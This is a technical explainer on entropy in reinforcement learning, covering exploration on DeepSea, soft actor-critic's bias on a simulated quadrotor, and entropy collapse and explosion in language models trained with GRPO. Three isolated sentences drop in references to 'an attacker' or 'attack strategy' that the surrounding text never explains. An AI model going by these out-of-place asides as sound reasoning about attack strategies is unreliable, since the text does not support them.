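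The learner also has to stick to a plan. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) considers a chain of L states with a reward of +1 or −1 at the end. At each state the learner either receives a small negative reward and continues, or leaves. Continuing is the best action with probability one half. A learner that continues with that probability at each state needs on the order of 2^L episodes to reach the end, as does soft Q-learning. Thompson sampling uses the same probability but draws once per episode and keeps to the result, so it needs two episodes on average. Entropy-regularised policies draw a new action at every step, so they follow a long plan only by chance.

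### How deep each method gets

Experiments with neural networks on DeepSea fit this arithmetic. Tarbouriech and colleagues report that soft Q-learning solves depths up to about 14 within 100,000 episodes. Random moves would need about 65,000 episodes on average to reach the reward once at depth 16 and 131,000 at depth 17, so soft Q-learning does little better than moving at random. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, O'Donoghue (2023) found the same limit of about 14 for an ordinary actor-critic (a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline) without an entropy term. Two methods that made some use of uncertainty reached about 50. One added a simple uncertainty bonus to the reward, and the other, Bootstrapped DQN, approximated Thompson sampling with an ensemble of value estimates.

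O'Donoghue's own method, ERSAC, solved depth 100. In a longer test at depth 250, it reached the goal within a million episodes in 99 of 100 runs. VAPOR-lite, developed by Tarbouriech and colleagues, solved depth 100 within 40,000 episodes.

Both methods retain an entropy term but connect it to what the learner doesn't know. In a problem with one state, ERSAC's objective is the expected reward plus

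σ²/(2β) + βH

where σ measures the uncertainty about the reward and H is the policy's entropy. The policy maximises this objective, while the algorithm adjusts β to minimise it. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives H = σ²/(2β²), or β = σ/√(2H). The entropy coefficient therefore shrinks as the learner's uncertainty does, with no fixed schedule. VAPOR-lite goes further and weights each action's contribution to the entropy by the uncertainty about that action. In Problem 1 the 98 slightly worse actions would get a weight of zero, so the bonus would no longer reward the learner for choosing them. O'Donoghue concludes that entropy regularisation alone produces only local variation, but that it becomes a sound method of exploration when combined with a carefully tuned uncertainty bonus. The mathematical guarantee applies to an exact solution of ERSAC's objective. The practical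 algorithm takes noisy gradient steps and has no proof behind it.

Ian Osband and Brendan O'Donoghue wrote or co-wrote all these papers and developed several of the winning methods. Osband also helped design DeepSea to expose undirected exploration. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*. They removed all rewards and measured how much of each environment a learner visited. Soft actor-critic, which explores only through its policy's entropy, covered little of a 50 × 50 DeepSea, a spiral maze or a simulated cheetah's range of velocities.

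Their results also show that directed exploration is hard to do well with neural networks. Thompson sampling, approximated with an ensemble of networks, did well in the maze but helped little on DeepSea, which the exact version handles easily. Random network distillation, which rewards the learner for reaching states where a network makes poor predictions, helped on DeepSea and the cheetah but failed in the maze. One reason is that a network's estimate of its own uncertainty can collapse in regions where it has no data, which are the regions worth visiting. Their own method, built to prevent this, matched or beat every other method they tested in all three environments.

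### A maze with no reward

Han and Sung (2021), in *A Max-Min Entropy Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, found that a maximum-entropy learner can end up exploring less than a uniform policy, which learns nothing, even when there is no reward and randomness is the learner's only goal. They placed soft actor-critic in a four-room maze of 100 by 100 units, always starting from the lower left corner, and counted the unit squares it visited. Averaged over 30 runs, it visited more squares than the uniform policy at first. After 300,000 steps it had almost stopped finding new squares, while the uniform policy kept finding them and overtook it.

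The objective favours the uniform policy because that policy has the highest possible entropy in every state. The fault is therefore in how soft actor-critic approximates the solution from samples.

Han and Sung traced it to a feedback loop. The learner trains on stored past experience, mostly from squares near the start. Each update raises the estimated future entropy of the squares it covers, so those near the start get higher estimates first. The policy then favours moves towards those squares, which makes its actions less random. This loss of randomness varies from square to square, which widens the gap between the estimates and pulls the policy back towards the start even more strongly.

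To test this explanation, they changed the weight on future entropy while keeping the reward for randomness in the current state. With a weight of zero, the learner explored about as widely as the uniform policy. It explored less widely as the weight rose to 0.1 and then to 1, the standard setting. So in this maze the harm came from including future entropy in the return, which separates maximum-entropy reinforcement learning from a plain entropy bonus. They also reversed the sign of the weight, so that the learner sought out states where its policy was least random and then made it more random there. This learner visited far more squares than either soft actor-critic or the uniform policy.

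However, the uniform policy explores slowly. An agent following it moves like a random walk, which in open space takes about four times as many steps to get twice as far. Even a learner that maximised entropy perfectly would spend much of its time retracing ground near the start.

### When exploration is not the bottleneck

Defenders of maximum-entropy methods can reply that few practical problems look like DeepSea, and O'Donoghue and colleagues concede much of this. They write that these methods can perform extremely well where efficient exploration is not a bottleneck, and that they are often easy to implement and combine with neural networks. Exact Thompson sampling is impractical for large problems because it needs a probability for every possible version of the environment. O'Donoghue adds that some of the most impressive results in deep reinforcement learning came from simple random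 variation.

Results on 57 Atari games support the reply. ERSAC matched the best median score of an actor-critic with a fixed entropy bonus of β = 0.02, which needed about 1.8 times as many frames. VAPOR-lite needed about half as many frames to match an agent without a bonus and about two thirds as many to match one with β = 0.01. These savings are useful but much smaller than the exponential gap on DeepSea. VAPOR-lite improved most in games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the entropy bonus had given A3C no clear lead.

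Whether exploration is the bottleneck depends on how often random variation already finds the reward. On a DeepSea grid of depth 10, a random policy reaches the corner about 98 times in 100,000 episodes, which is often enough to learn from. At depth 30, it has about one chance in 10,000 of reaching the corner at least once in the same number of episodes. Many tasks are like the shallow grid, including those where the reward rises gradually as behaviour improves or where the starting policy sometimes succeeds.

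More randomness also worsens performance on tasks that need little exploration. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran soft Q-learning on a suite of small tests, using the value of β that worked best on DeepSea. It did poorly on a simple bandit and on recognising handwritten digits, which they attributed to too many random actions.

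## A quadrotor that needs precise actions

Even with unlimited training, maximum-entropy learning may favour a bad outcome because that outcome leaves more room for random actions. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, traced such a failure in soft actor-critic (SAC) when it flew a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

### Soft actor-critic

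SAC, as Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe it, trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the soft Q-value of each action in each state: the reward the learner can expect after taking the action, plus β times the entropy of its later choices. To train the critic, SAC takes a recorded step, in which action a in state s led to reward r and state s′. It samples a new action a′ from the current policy and moves Q(s, a) towards

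r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − β log π(a′|s′)]

where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The average of −log π(a′|s′) is the policy's entropy in s′, so a state where the policy acts randomly raises the value of every action that leads there. The actor then moves towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q/β), the same exponential rule as in the bandit.

SAC stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from each many times, whereas PPO discards its data after a few updates. The 2018 version also adjusts β automatically, raising it when the policy's entropy is below a target and lowering it when the entropy is above.

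### SAC and PPO on the same drone

Zhang and colleagues' quadrotor had to follow a target moving along a simple path. At each step, its reward was reduced by five times its distance from the target, plus a penalty for tilting. The learner controlled only the thrust and pitch in the simplified version, but set the speeds of all four rotors in the realistic one. SAC quickly learned to fly the simplified drone but always failed on the realistic one, while PPO, which had no entropy bonus, could learn to fly it. SAC's average return on the realistic drone was −475 with β fixed at 0.2 and −667 with automatic tuning. The paper shows PPO's returns only as learning curves, which end higher than SAC's.

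SAC also did worse than PPO at steering a car along a bend at high speed and at making a small four-legged robot walk. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, at getting around a wall, and on Hopper, where earlier work had found that randomness helps.

These comparisons alone do not show that entropy caused the failures. The realistic drone has twice as many controls as the simplified one, and SAC differs from PPO in many ways besides its entropy term.

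### Why a forgiving region can win

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to a few critical moments. When the drone starts to sink, for example, only a narrow range of rotor speeds will keep it on the path, so a policy that flies well must have low entropy at that point. Once the drone has strayed too far to recover, all actions lead to similarly poor results, so acting randomly does no further harm. The extra entropy raises the critic's value estimates for those states, and the critic's updates pass the increase back to the earlier actions that led to them. As a result, an imprecise action can end up with a higher value than the precise one.

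In the paper's smallest example, half of the possible first actions lead to a narrow branch and half to a wide one. The learner then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the narrow branch, it earns 1 if the number is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the wide branch, it earns −1 whatever it picks.

With continuous actions, a uniform choice over a range of width w has an entropy of log w, which is negative when w is below 1. Spreading actions over the narrow branch's good window, which is 0.2 wide, gives log 0.2, or −1.61 nats. Spreading them over the whole range in the wide branch gives log 2, or 0.69 nats. Leaving out a small discount, the soft values of the branches are

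narrow: 1 − 1.61β

wide: −1 + 0.69β

The narrow branch leads by 2 − 2.30β, so the ranking flips at β ≈ 0.87. The last two columns of this table compare the resulting policy with one that has only an entropy bonus in the loss:

| β | Value of narrow branch | Value of wide branch | Chance of choosing narrow, maximum-entropy return | Chance of choosing narrow, bonus in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
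| 0.2 | 0.68 | −0.86 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.65 | 85% | 98% |
| 0.87 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.31 | 42% | 88% |
| 2 | −2.22 | 0.39 | 21% | 73% |

At β = 1, the maximum-entropy objective ranks the narrow branch lower, but the risk of missing the window has almost no effect on that ranking. The ideal policy in that branch misses less than once in 100 million tries, so it would earn 1 almost every time. An entropy bonus in the loss ignores later entropy, so the policy always prefers the narrow branch, though it becomes more random as β grows. By the same arithmetic, an attack strategy that works only in a few exact wordings can rank below a weaker one that works in many.

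When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this example at β = 1, its policy settled in the middle of the wrong half, while PPO chose the correct half. SAC's bell-shaped policy made the bias worse because its standard deviation in the narrow branch had shrunk to 0.027 to keep its tails out of the −20 region. This gives an entropy of about −2.2 nats instead of −1.61.

The quadrotor experiments used β = 0.2, which would give the right answer in the two-branch example. But the entropy bonus adds up over the many steps of a flight. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, one extra nat of entropy at every later step counts as much as 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20 units of return.

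The paper also proves that inserting extra states like these after a chosen state can make the maximum-entropy optimum there follow any distribution of actions, without changing the policy that earns the most reward. The extra states change the value of the next states, so the construction can only separate actions that lead to different next states. This is a worst case, in which someone designs the task to mislead the learner. Whether real control tasks contain such traps has to be tested by experiment.

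### Comparing values with and without entropy

Zhang and colleagues looked for traps in the car and quadrotor tasks by training a second critic alongside SAC's own and comparing the two at critical moments. The second critic learned from the same recorded steps but without the entropy term, and SAC's policy did not use this critic.

In one example, the car was about to leave the track. SAC's critic gave high values to a broad region of actions, and the action at the centre of that region steered the car further off course. The second critic gave its highest values to a small region of actions that braked and steered the car back, as PPO had learned to do. In another example, the quadrotor needed to climb. SAC applied too little thrust, while the second critic gave its highest values to an action that would have lifted the drone towards the path. Both critics were trained on the same data,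 so a lack of experience cannot explain the difference. The researchers picked these moments as illustrations, so they do not show how often the critics differed.

The researchers then used the second critic to correct the policy. Their variant, SAC-AdaEnt, samples several actions in each state and checks how similar the two critics' values are. Where they differ too much, it updates the actor with the values that leave out entropy. Average returns, with standard deviations, were:

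| Task | SAC, β = 0.2 | SAC, automatic β | SAC-AdaEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Car | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is the best evidence for their account because SAC-AdaEnt changes only how the actor uses future entropy and keeps the rest of SAC, including the replay buffer. The improvement on the car is smaller than the spread between runs. Automatic tuning made the quadrotor perform worse, perhaps because it sets one β for all states when only a few cause the problem. The researchers did not propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, since comparing the critics properly would take too many samples when there are many controls. The same correction also did not fix soft Q-learning, whose quadrotor score rose only from −6,083 to −4,499.

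Yu, Zhang and Xu had already tried a simpler change in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022). Their method, SACLite, removes entropy from the critic in every state and keeps it only in the actor's update. It did much better than SAC on two of four robot-arm tasks and about equally well on four walking and running tasks.

They also found a second way that future entropy can mislead the learner. In one example, each step has a reward of −0.05 until the learner reaches a goal that ends the episode. At β = 0.2, a fully random policy collects an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so it gains 0.09 a step by never finishing. A simulated two-legged walker had the same problem. Partway through training, it did the splits and stayed there, collecting the entropy bonus until time ran out.

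*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) supports the same remedy for tasks with discrete actions. It reports that standard SAC failed on some games as its policy's entropy collapsed, and that removing entropy from the critic solved the problem.

### Other reasons SAC and PPO differ

Other researchers have had similar trouble with SAC on quadrotors. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) left SAC out of its quadrotor tests because earlier work found that it learned no meaningful controller, while PPO learned to follow a path. But entropy may not be the cause. *Bridging the Gap* attributes SAC's poor record on simulated legged robots partly to badly chosen action limits, slow propagation of rewards, and software that treated running out of time as a failure. With these problems fixed and a smaller initial spread of actions, SAC matched PPO on seven robots while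 keeping the entropy term.

SAC can also outperform PPO on a task that demands precision. In *PPO vs. SAC*, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu (2026) trained a simulated two-armed space robot to bring both hands to their targets and to within 15° of the right heading. The distance tolerance tightened to 1 cm. SAC succeeded in 78.6% of attempts and PPO in 7.4%. PPO's policy tended to hover near the targets, collecting the small rewards for being close. In a one-seed test without those rewards, SAC still succeeded 54% of the time and PPO never did. The researchers credit the replay buffer, which let SAC learn many times from each rare success.

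SAC's settings also allowed precise actions. SAC tuned β towards an entropy of −8 nats over eight joint movements, which is the entropy of a policy that chooses each movement uniformly from about 18% of its range.

Shen and Chan (2026), in *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics*, also suggests that replay helps explain SAC's advantage over PPO. The study modelled the delay in each motor but let the learner control only thrust at first. SAC and TD3 learned to hover, but PPO did not. TD3 scored slightly higher than SAC, although it has a replay buffer and no entropy term. These results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that SAC can fly a drone with few controls. They also show that comparing SAC with PPO is a poor test of entropy. Experiments that change only the entropy term, such as SAC-AdaEnt and SACLite, are better evidence.

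### The case for preferring tolerant regions

Zhang and colleagues do not consider maximum-entropy methods unsuitable for control in general. They attribute SAC's success on Hopper to the same distortion of values. In their account, the policy leaned into a risky posture to which the critic without entropy gave a low value at that stage, and this led to better movement later.

Preferring states that tolerate many actions can also protect a policy when conditions change. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximising reward plus entropy amounts to maximising reward against an opponent who can alter the rewards within limits.

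A one-step problem with β = 1 shows why. Suppose the opponent sees the policy and then changes the rewards of n actions, but exp(old reward − new reward), averaged over the actions, may not exceed 1. The opponent does most damage by lowering the reward of each action by log(n p(a)), which hits the policy's favourite actions hardest and raises the rewards of those it rarely picks. The policy's expected reward then becomes

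Σ p(a) r(a) + H − log n

This is the maximum-entropy objective minus a constant. In the three-lever bandit, a policy that always pulls A earns 1 normally but −0.10 against this opponent. The policy for β = 1 earns 0.80 normally and 0.72 in the worst case.

Eysenbach and Levine extended the result to changes in how the environment responds to actions. The range of changes it covers grows with the policy's entropy, so strong protection needs a large β, which also worsens the bias against precise solutions. Guaranteeing robustness for the real reward also requires training on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the real one.

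Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg in a hole, then searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. For small shifts, policies trained with and without entropy both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, because it had learned many routes to the hole, and beyond 2 cm both failed.

This robustness may be possible without the bias. Yu and colleagues trained SAC and SACLite to cross a small map, then added an obstacle that neither had met in training. SACLite, whose critic ignores entropy, scored 9.68 and SAC scored 9.46. The best possible score without the obstacle was about 10.3. A random policy seems to have been enough to get around the obstacle, without any reward for reaching states where the agent can act more randomly. However, this was one simple task, and nobody has proved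 a guarantee for SACLite like the one for maximum-entropy learning.

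## Why entropy falls in language models trained by reinforcement

Soft actor-critic failed on the quadrotor because its objective put too much value on randomness. Language models trained by reinforcement without an entropy bonus tend to have the opposite problem and lose most of their randomness, often early in training. The best-studied case is mathematics, where a program checks each final answer against the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

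### Token entropy and its average

Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of that distribution is the token entropy at that position. Researchers usually average it over all positions in a response, then over responses to many prompts.

Average entropy per token does not show where a model is uncertain. If one token in ten has an entropy of 1 nat and the rest have none, the average is 0.1 nats, the same as if every token had an entropy of 0.1 nats. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however".

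A low average entropy per token can still leave many possible responses, because the entropies of successive tokens add up. At an average of 0.018 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a total entropy of 18 nats, the same as a uniform choice among about 66 million responses. Many of the model's possible responses may differ only in wording.

### A curve that links reward to entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every run, entropy dropped sharply and then fell slowly towards zero, while the score on validation problems rose sharply and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 training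 steps.

They found that a simple formula fits the relation between the two:

R = −a exp(H) + b

In the equation R = b − ae^H, R is the validation score, H is the average token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, the score is 16% at an entropy of 1 nat, 37% at 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. The score rises 21 points as entropy falls from 1 nat to 0.5, but only two points as it falls from 0.1 to zero. Because entropy can't fall below zero, the score can't exceed b − a, which is 50% in this example.

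Cui and colleagues used the formula to predict the scores of several Qwen2.5 models over 200 training steps, based on the 36 steps before them. The typical error was about one percentage point. The formula's constants were the same for three training algorithms and changed smoothly with model size.

Two quantities that change quickly at first and then level off together will trace a smooth curve whether or not one causes the other, so a good fit does not show that a model must lose entropy to improve. Cui and colleagues offered the formula only for training without intervention, and noted that different patterns had appeared in studies with other models or data.

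Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, kept entropy close to its starting level by switching on an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus, so the model could improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

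### Entropy falls when likely tokens earn the reward

The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's score z(a) is −p(a)(log p(a) + H), as for the levers of the bandit. If an update changes each score by Δz(a), the entropy changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(a)(log p(a) + H) Δz(a) = −Cov(log p, Δz)

The second step holds because the average of log p(a) is −H. The covariance is positive when the tokens that were already likely also get the larger increases in score. In a policy-gradient step with learning rate η, the increase is

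Δz(a) = η p(a) A(a)

where A(a) is the token's advantage. Entropy therefore tends to fall when likely tokens have high advantages and to rise when rare tokens do. Cui and colleagues derived this result for a policy with a separate score for each action in each state. In a real network, raising one token's score also shifts others, so there the formula is a rougher guide.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.673 nats. If the more likely token earns the reward and its probability rises to 0.7, entropy falls to 0.611. If the less likely token earns the reward and the probabilities become equal, entropy rises to 0.693. This rise is temporary if the same token keeps earning the reward, because entropy falls back to 0.611 when the token's probability reaches 0.7, and then towards zero as the probability approaches 1.

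The covariance is usually positive because a pretrained model already tends to give right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. Cui and colleagues measured it while training a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it stayed positive throughout, closely tracking the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's most probable answer is more often right, than on hard ones.

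A few tokens account for most of the fall in entropy. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.1. Those tokens contribute about 0.006 to the overall average, so without them it would be negative and the formula would predict a rise in entropy. This explains how Cui and colleagues could change the whole entropy curve by restricting the updates on at most about two tokens in a thousand.

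### Why chance alone lowers entropy

The covariance describes a single update. Over many updates, entropy can also fall because of sampling noise. Suppose the two tokens are equally good, and chance moves the first one's probability from 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.5, with equal odds. The average probability is still 0.6, but the average entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.652 nats, because a step towards certainty lowers entropy more than an equal step away from certainty raises it.

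Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, proved a general version of this result. They considered a model trained repeatedly on its own samples, with a reward of 1 for every sample and no baseline. To a first approximation, the probabilities do not change on average, but the expected entropy falls if entropy curves downwards along each update, as it does in the two-token example. The proof also covers a reward of −1 for every sample. In that case, most updates raise entropy because they penalise likely samples, but the occasional falls are large enough to outweigh the rises.

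This is the same kind of random walk that Williams described for a learner with two actions. GRPO avoids the simplest case, because it makes no update when all outputs in a group earn the same reward. But when some outputs succeed and others fail, the successful ones gain probability over equally good outputs that the model happened not to sample. An attacker could lose one of two equally successful strategies this way.

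### What speeds up the fall and what slows it

Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on about 17,000 problems with different versions of GRPO. The table gives the entropy they reported for each version and the trained model's results on five sets of mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

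| Version of GRPO | Entropy in nats | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower clipping limit widened to 28% | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Lower clipping limit narrowed to 12% | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
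| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| No tokens with negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| No tokens with positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

Clipping affects entropy because its limits are proportional to a token's old probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a successful token at 0.01 stops gaining once it passes 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never affects it. The upper limit therefore restrains rare tokens while common ones keep growing, and raising it to 28% lets the rare ones grow more. The lower limit protects rare tokens that appeared in failed answers, so widening it lets their probabilities fall further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this bias and shows that adjusting the two limits is enough to prevent entropy collapse on mathematical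 tasks.

The number of updates matters because GRPO usually splits each batch into parts and updates the model after each part, so every update after the first uses samples from a slightly outdated policy. These off-policy updates made entropy fall faster with the default clipping limits and rise faster with the higher upper limit.

Less varied training data also lowered entropy. The researchers compared subsets of similar problems with random subsets of the same size, and the similar problems gave lower entropy at every size but one. A model trained on 616 problems was still about as accurate as one trained on all 17,000.

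The last two rows of the table show the effects of positive and negative advantages separately. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers the probability of all the others. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so they gain most often. A negative advantage does the reverse. Training without negative advantages gave the lowest entropy in the table, and training without positive ones gave the highest.

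Jin, Gao and colleagues also found that entropy collapse went along with poorer calibration. Calibration here means how much more probability a model gives its correct answers than its wrong ones. GRPO raised the probability of both and narrowed the gap between them. A small negative entropy coefficient, which rewards certainty, strengthened both effects, and a small positive one weakened them. The positive coefficient's effect on the gap is more informative, because an entropy bonus lowers confidence almost by definition.

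*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared training objectives on AIME problems and on AppWorld, which tests agents on tasks in simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. Those trained with RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others and makes a single update per batch, lost much less. Two variants with asymmetric clipping also preserved more entropy than GRPO: DAPO, which uses the 28% upper limit, and GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

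They also traced some of the collapse to rounding. Many training systems store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. These systems round a token's old and new log-probabilities before calculating the ratio used for clipping. Near a log-probability of −5, the format can represent only multiples of 1/32, so rounding can change the ratio by up to about 3%. Rounding affects rare tokens most, because the gaps between representable numbers widen as log-probabilities move away from zero.

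Rounding errors in the log-probabilities do not cancel out, because exponentiating an error that averages zero gives a number slightly above 1 on average. Petrenko and colleagues found that rounding made tokens reach the upper clipping limit more often and the lower one less often, the opposite of what DAPO's clipping is meant to do. When they stopped rounding the log-probabilities and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose quickly instead of collapsing. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They suggested that some previously reported collapses may have been artefacts of numerical precision.

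### Whether low entropy is itself the harm

Petrenko and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that losing entropy does damage. Runs with more entropy over the whole of training reached higher accuracy, especially on AppWorld, while entropy in the last few steps mattered little. Models with low entropy were also harder to retrain. When the researchers trained models on AIME and then on AppWorld, or in the reverse order, those whose entropy had collapsed under GRPO did much worse on the second task than those that had kept their entropy. But the models had been trained with different algorithms, so entropy was not the only difference.

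Preserving more entropy did not, however, reliably improve accuracy. In the table above, entropy varies about sixtyfold, while average accuracy stays between 42% and 45%. Jin, Gao and colleagues also tracked entropy and accuracy during training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose as entropy fell, with a correlation of −0.89. The correlation was +0.63 on a test of following instructions and weak on the mathematics sets. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the model with 7 billion parameters still solved 71% of a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 77% for the best method tested.

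The last column of the table better supports the worry about low entropy. The two versions with the lowest entropy solved about 68% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, while the three with the highest solved about 74%. These figures are noisy, since one extra AIME problem adds 0.7 points, but they suggest that losing entropy narrows the range of problems a model can solve more than it lowers the model's typical performance. An attacker could likewise keep a high success rate while losing its rarer strategies.

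Several studies have gone further and trained models to reduce their entropy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used low entropy as the only reward, with no check on whether answers were right. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, this matched or beat GRPO and RLOO trained on 60,000 labelled examples. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps. The researchers also pretrained a model from scratch on data without the test problems, to rule out earlier exposure to them. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes a method that minimises the entropy of answers' meanings rather than of their tokens, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on mathematics from 33.7% to 51.6%.

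Training a model to favour its likeliest answer can raise accuracy without any information about which answers are right, provided that the likeliest answer is usually correct. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 on every problem, and the likelier answer is right on 70% of them. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. If training makes it always choose the likelier answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but it can no longer solve the other 30% of problems, which it could previously have solved with enough attempts. If the likelier answer were right on only 40% of problems, the same training would lower accuracy from 48% to 40%.

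That is probably not the whole explanation, because rewarding higher entropy can also help. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses an experiment in which entropy regularisation with no reward for correct answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on the same 500 problems by 27.4%. If both raising and lowering entropy improve a model, part of the gain may come from abilities that almost any small amount of training brings out.

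Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained for longer in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* and found that the gains did not last. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems, using four rewards for certainty, and compared the results with GRPO, which rewarded programs that passed tests. With low token entropy as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps and then fell to 13.9% by step 160. GRPO was slower but reached 15.4% by step 100. Of the four certainty rewards, final accuracy was lowest, at 9.3%, with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform.

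The models became more certain without solving the problems. In most runs, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer and lost much of their reasoning. The main text reports this for all four rewards, but an appendix describes some runs in which responses instead grew to the 8,192-token limit. Certainty rose for both correct and incorrect programs, so it became less useful for telling them apart. Training with GRPO preserved most of the entropy over the same 100 steps, perhaps because failed tests kept lowering the probability of wrong answers even when the model was confident in them.

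Jin, Zhao and colleagues then tried to recover the collapsed models with 40 steps of GRPO. GRPO reached 15.1% from step 50 of the self-certainty run, about as good as training from scratch, but only 12.0% from step 105. They concluded that late collapse is difficult to reverse, but the model trained to minimise token entropy recovered to 14.8% from the same step. At step 105, both models had an average surprise of about 0.13 or 0.14 nats per token, so entropy alone does not explain why only one recovered.

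## Language models with an entropy bonus, and why training breaks down

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy when a language model loses its randomness too early, but its coefficient, β, is hard to set. A small β does almost nothing, while one only a few times larger can cause an entropy explosion, a runaway rise in entropy that turns the model's outputs into noise. A large vocabulary and long outputs both contribute to the problem.

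### A tipping point in the coefficient

Suppose a model picks one token from a vocabulary of 150,000, about the size of the vocabulary in Qwen models. One token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. By the exponential rule, the policy that maximises expected reward plus the bonus picks the right token with probability

exp(1/β) / (exp(1/β) + 149,999)

| β | Chance of the right token | Entropy in nats |
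|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.006 |
| 0.07 | 91% | 1.3 |
| 0.084 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 10.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 11.9 |

When β doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, the policy goes from almost always choosing the right token to usually choosing a wrong one. At β = 0.1 the right token is still 22,000 times as likely as any single wrong token, but there are 150,000 wrong tokens, so together they are more likely. With a vocabulary of three and the same β, the policy would choose the right token 99.99% of the time.

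A policy that always picks the right token gets a reward of 1 and no entropy bonus. A policy that picks uniformly from 150,000 tokens gets almost no reward but an entropy bonus of β ln 150,000, or about 11.9β. The two policies score the same at β = 1/ln(150,000), about 0.084, and above that value the uniform policy scores higher.

Now suppose the model writes T tokens and only one complete response earns the reward. There are 150,000^T possible responses, so the maximum entropy is T times as large and the tipping point falls to

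1 / (T ln 150,000)

This is 0.00084 for 100 tokens and 0.000084 for 1,000 tokens. Averaging the entropy over the response's tokens does not help if training also divides the reward term by the response length, as GRPO does, because the balance between the entropy and reward terms stays the same.

That formula applies when the objective counts the entropy of the whole response, as in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. A plain entropy bonus in the loss does less harm, because a token gets no credit for the randomness of later tokens. But a correct early token leads to reward only if all the later tokens are correct too, so randomness in later tokens weakens the incentive to get earlier ones right. Working backwards from the last token, we find that at β = 0.05 the chance of success collapses once the response is longer than about 170 tokens. For a 1,000-token response, it collapses once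 β exceeds about 0.046.

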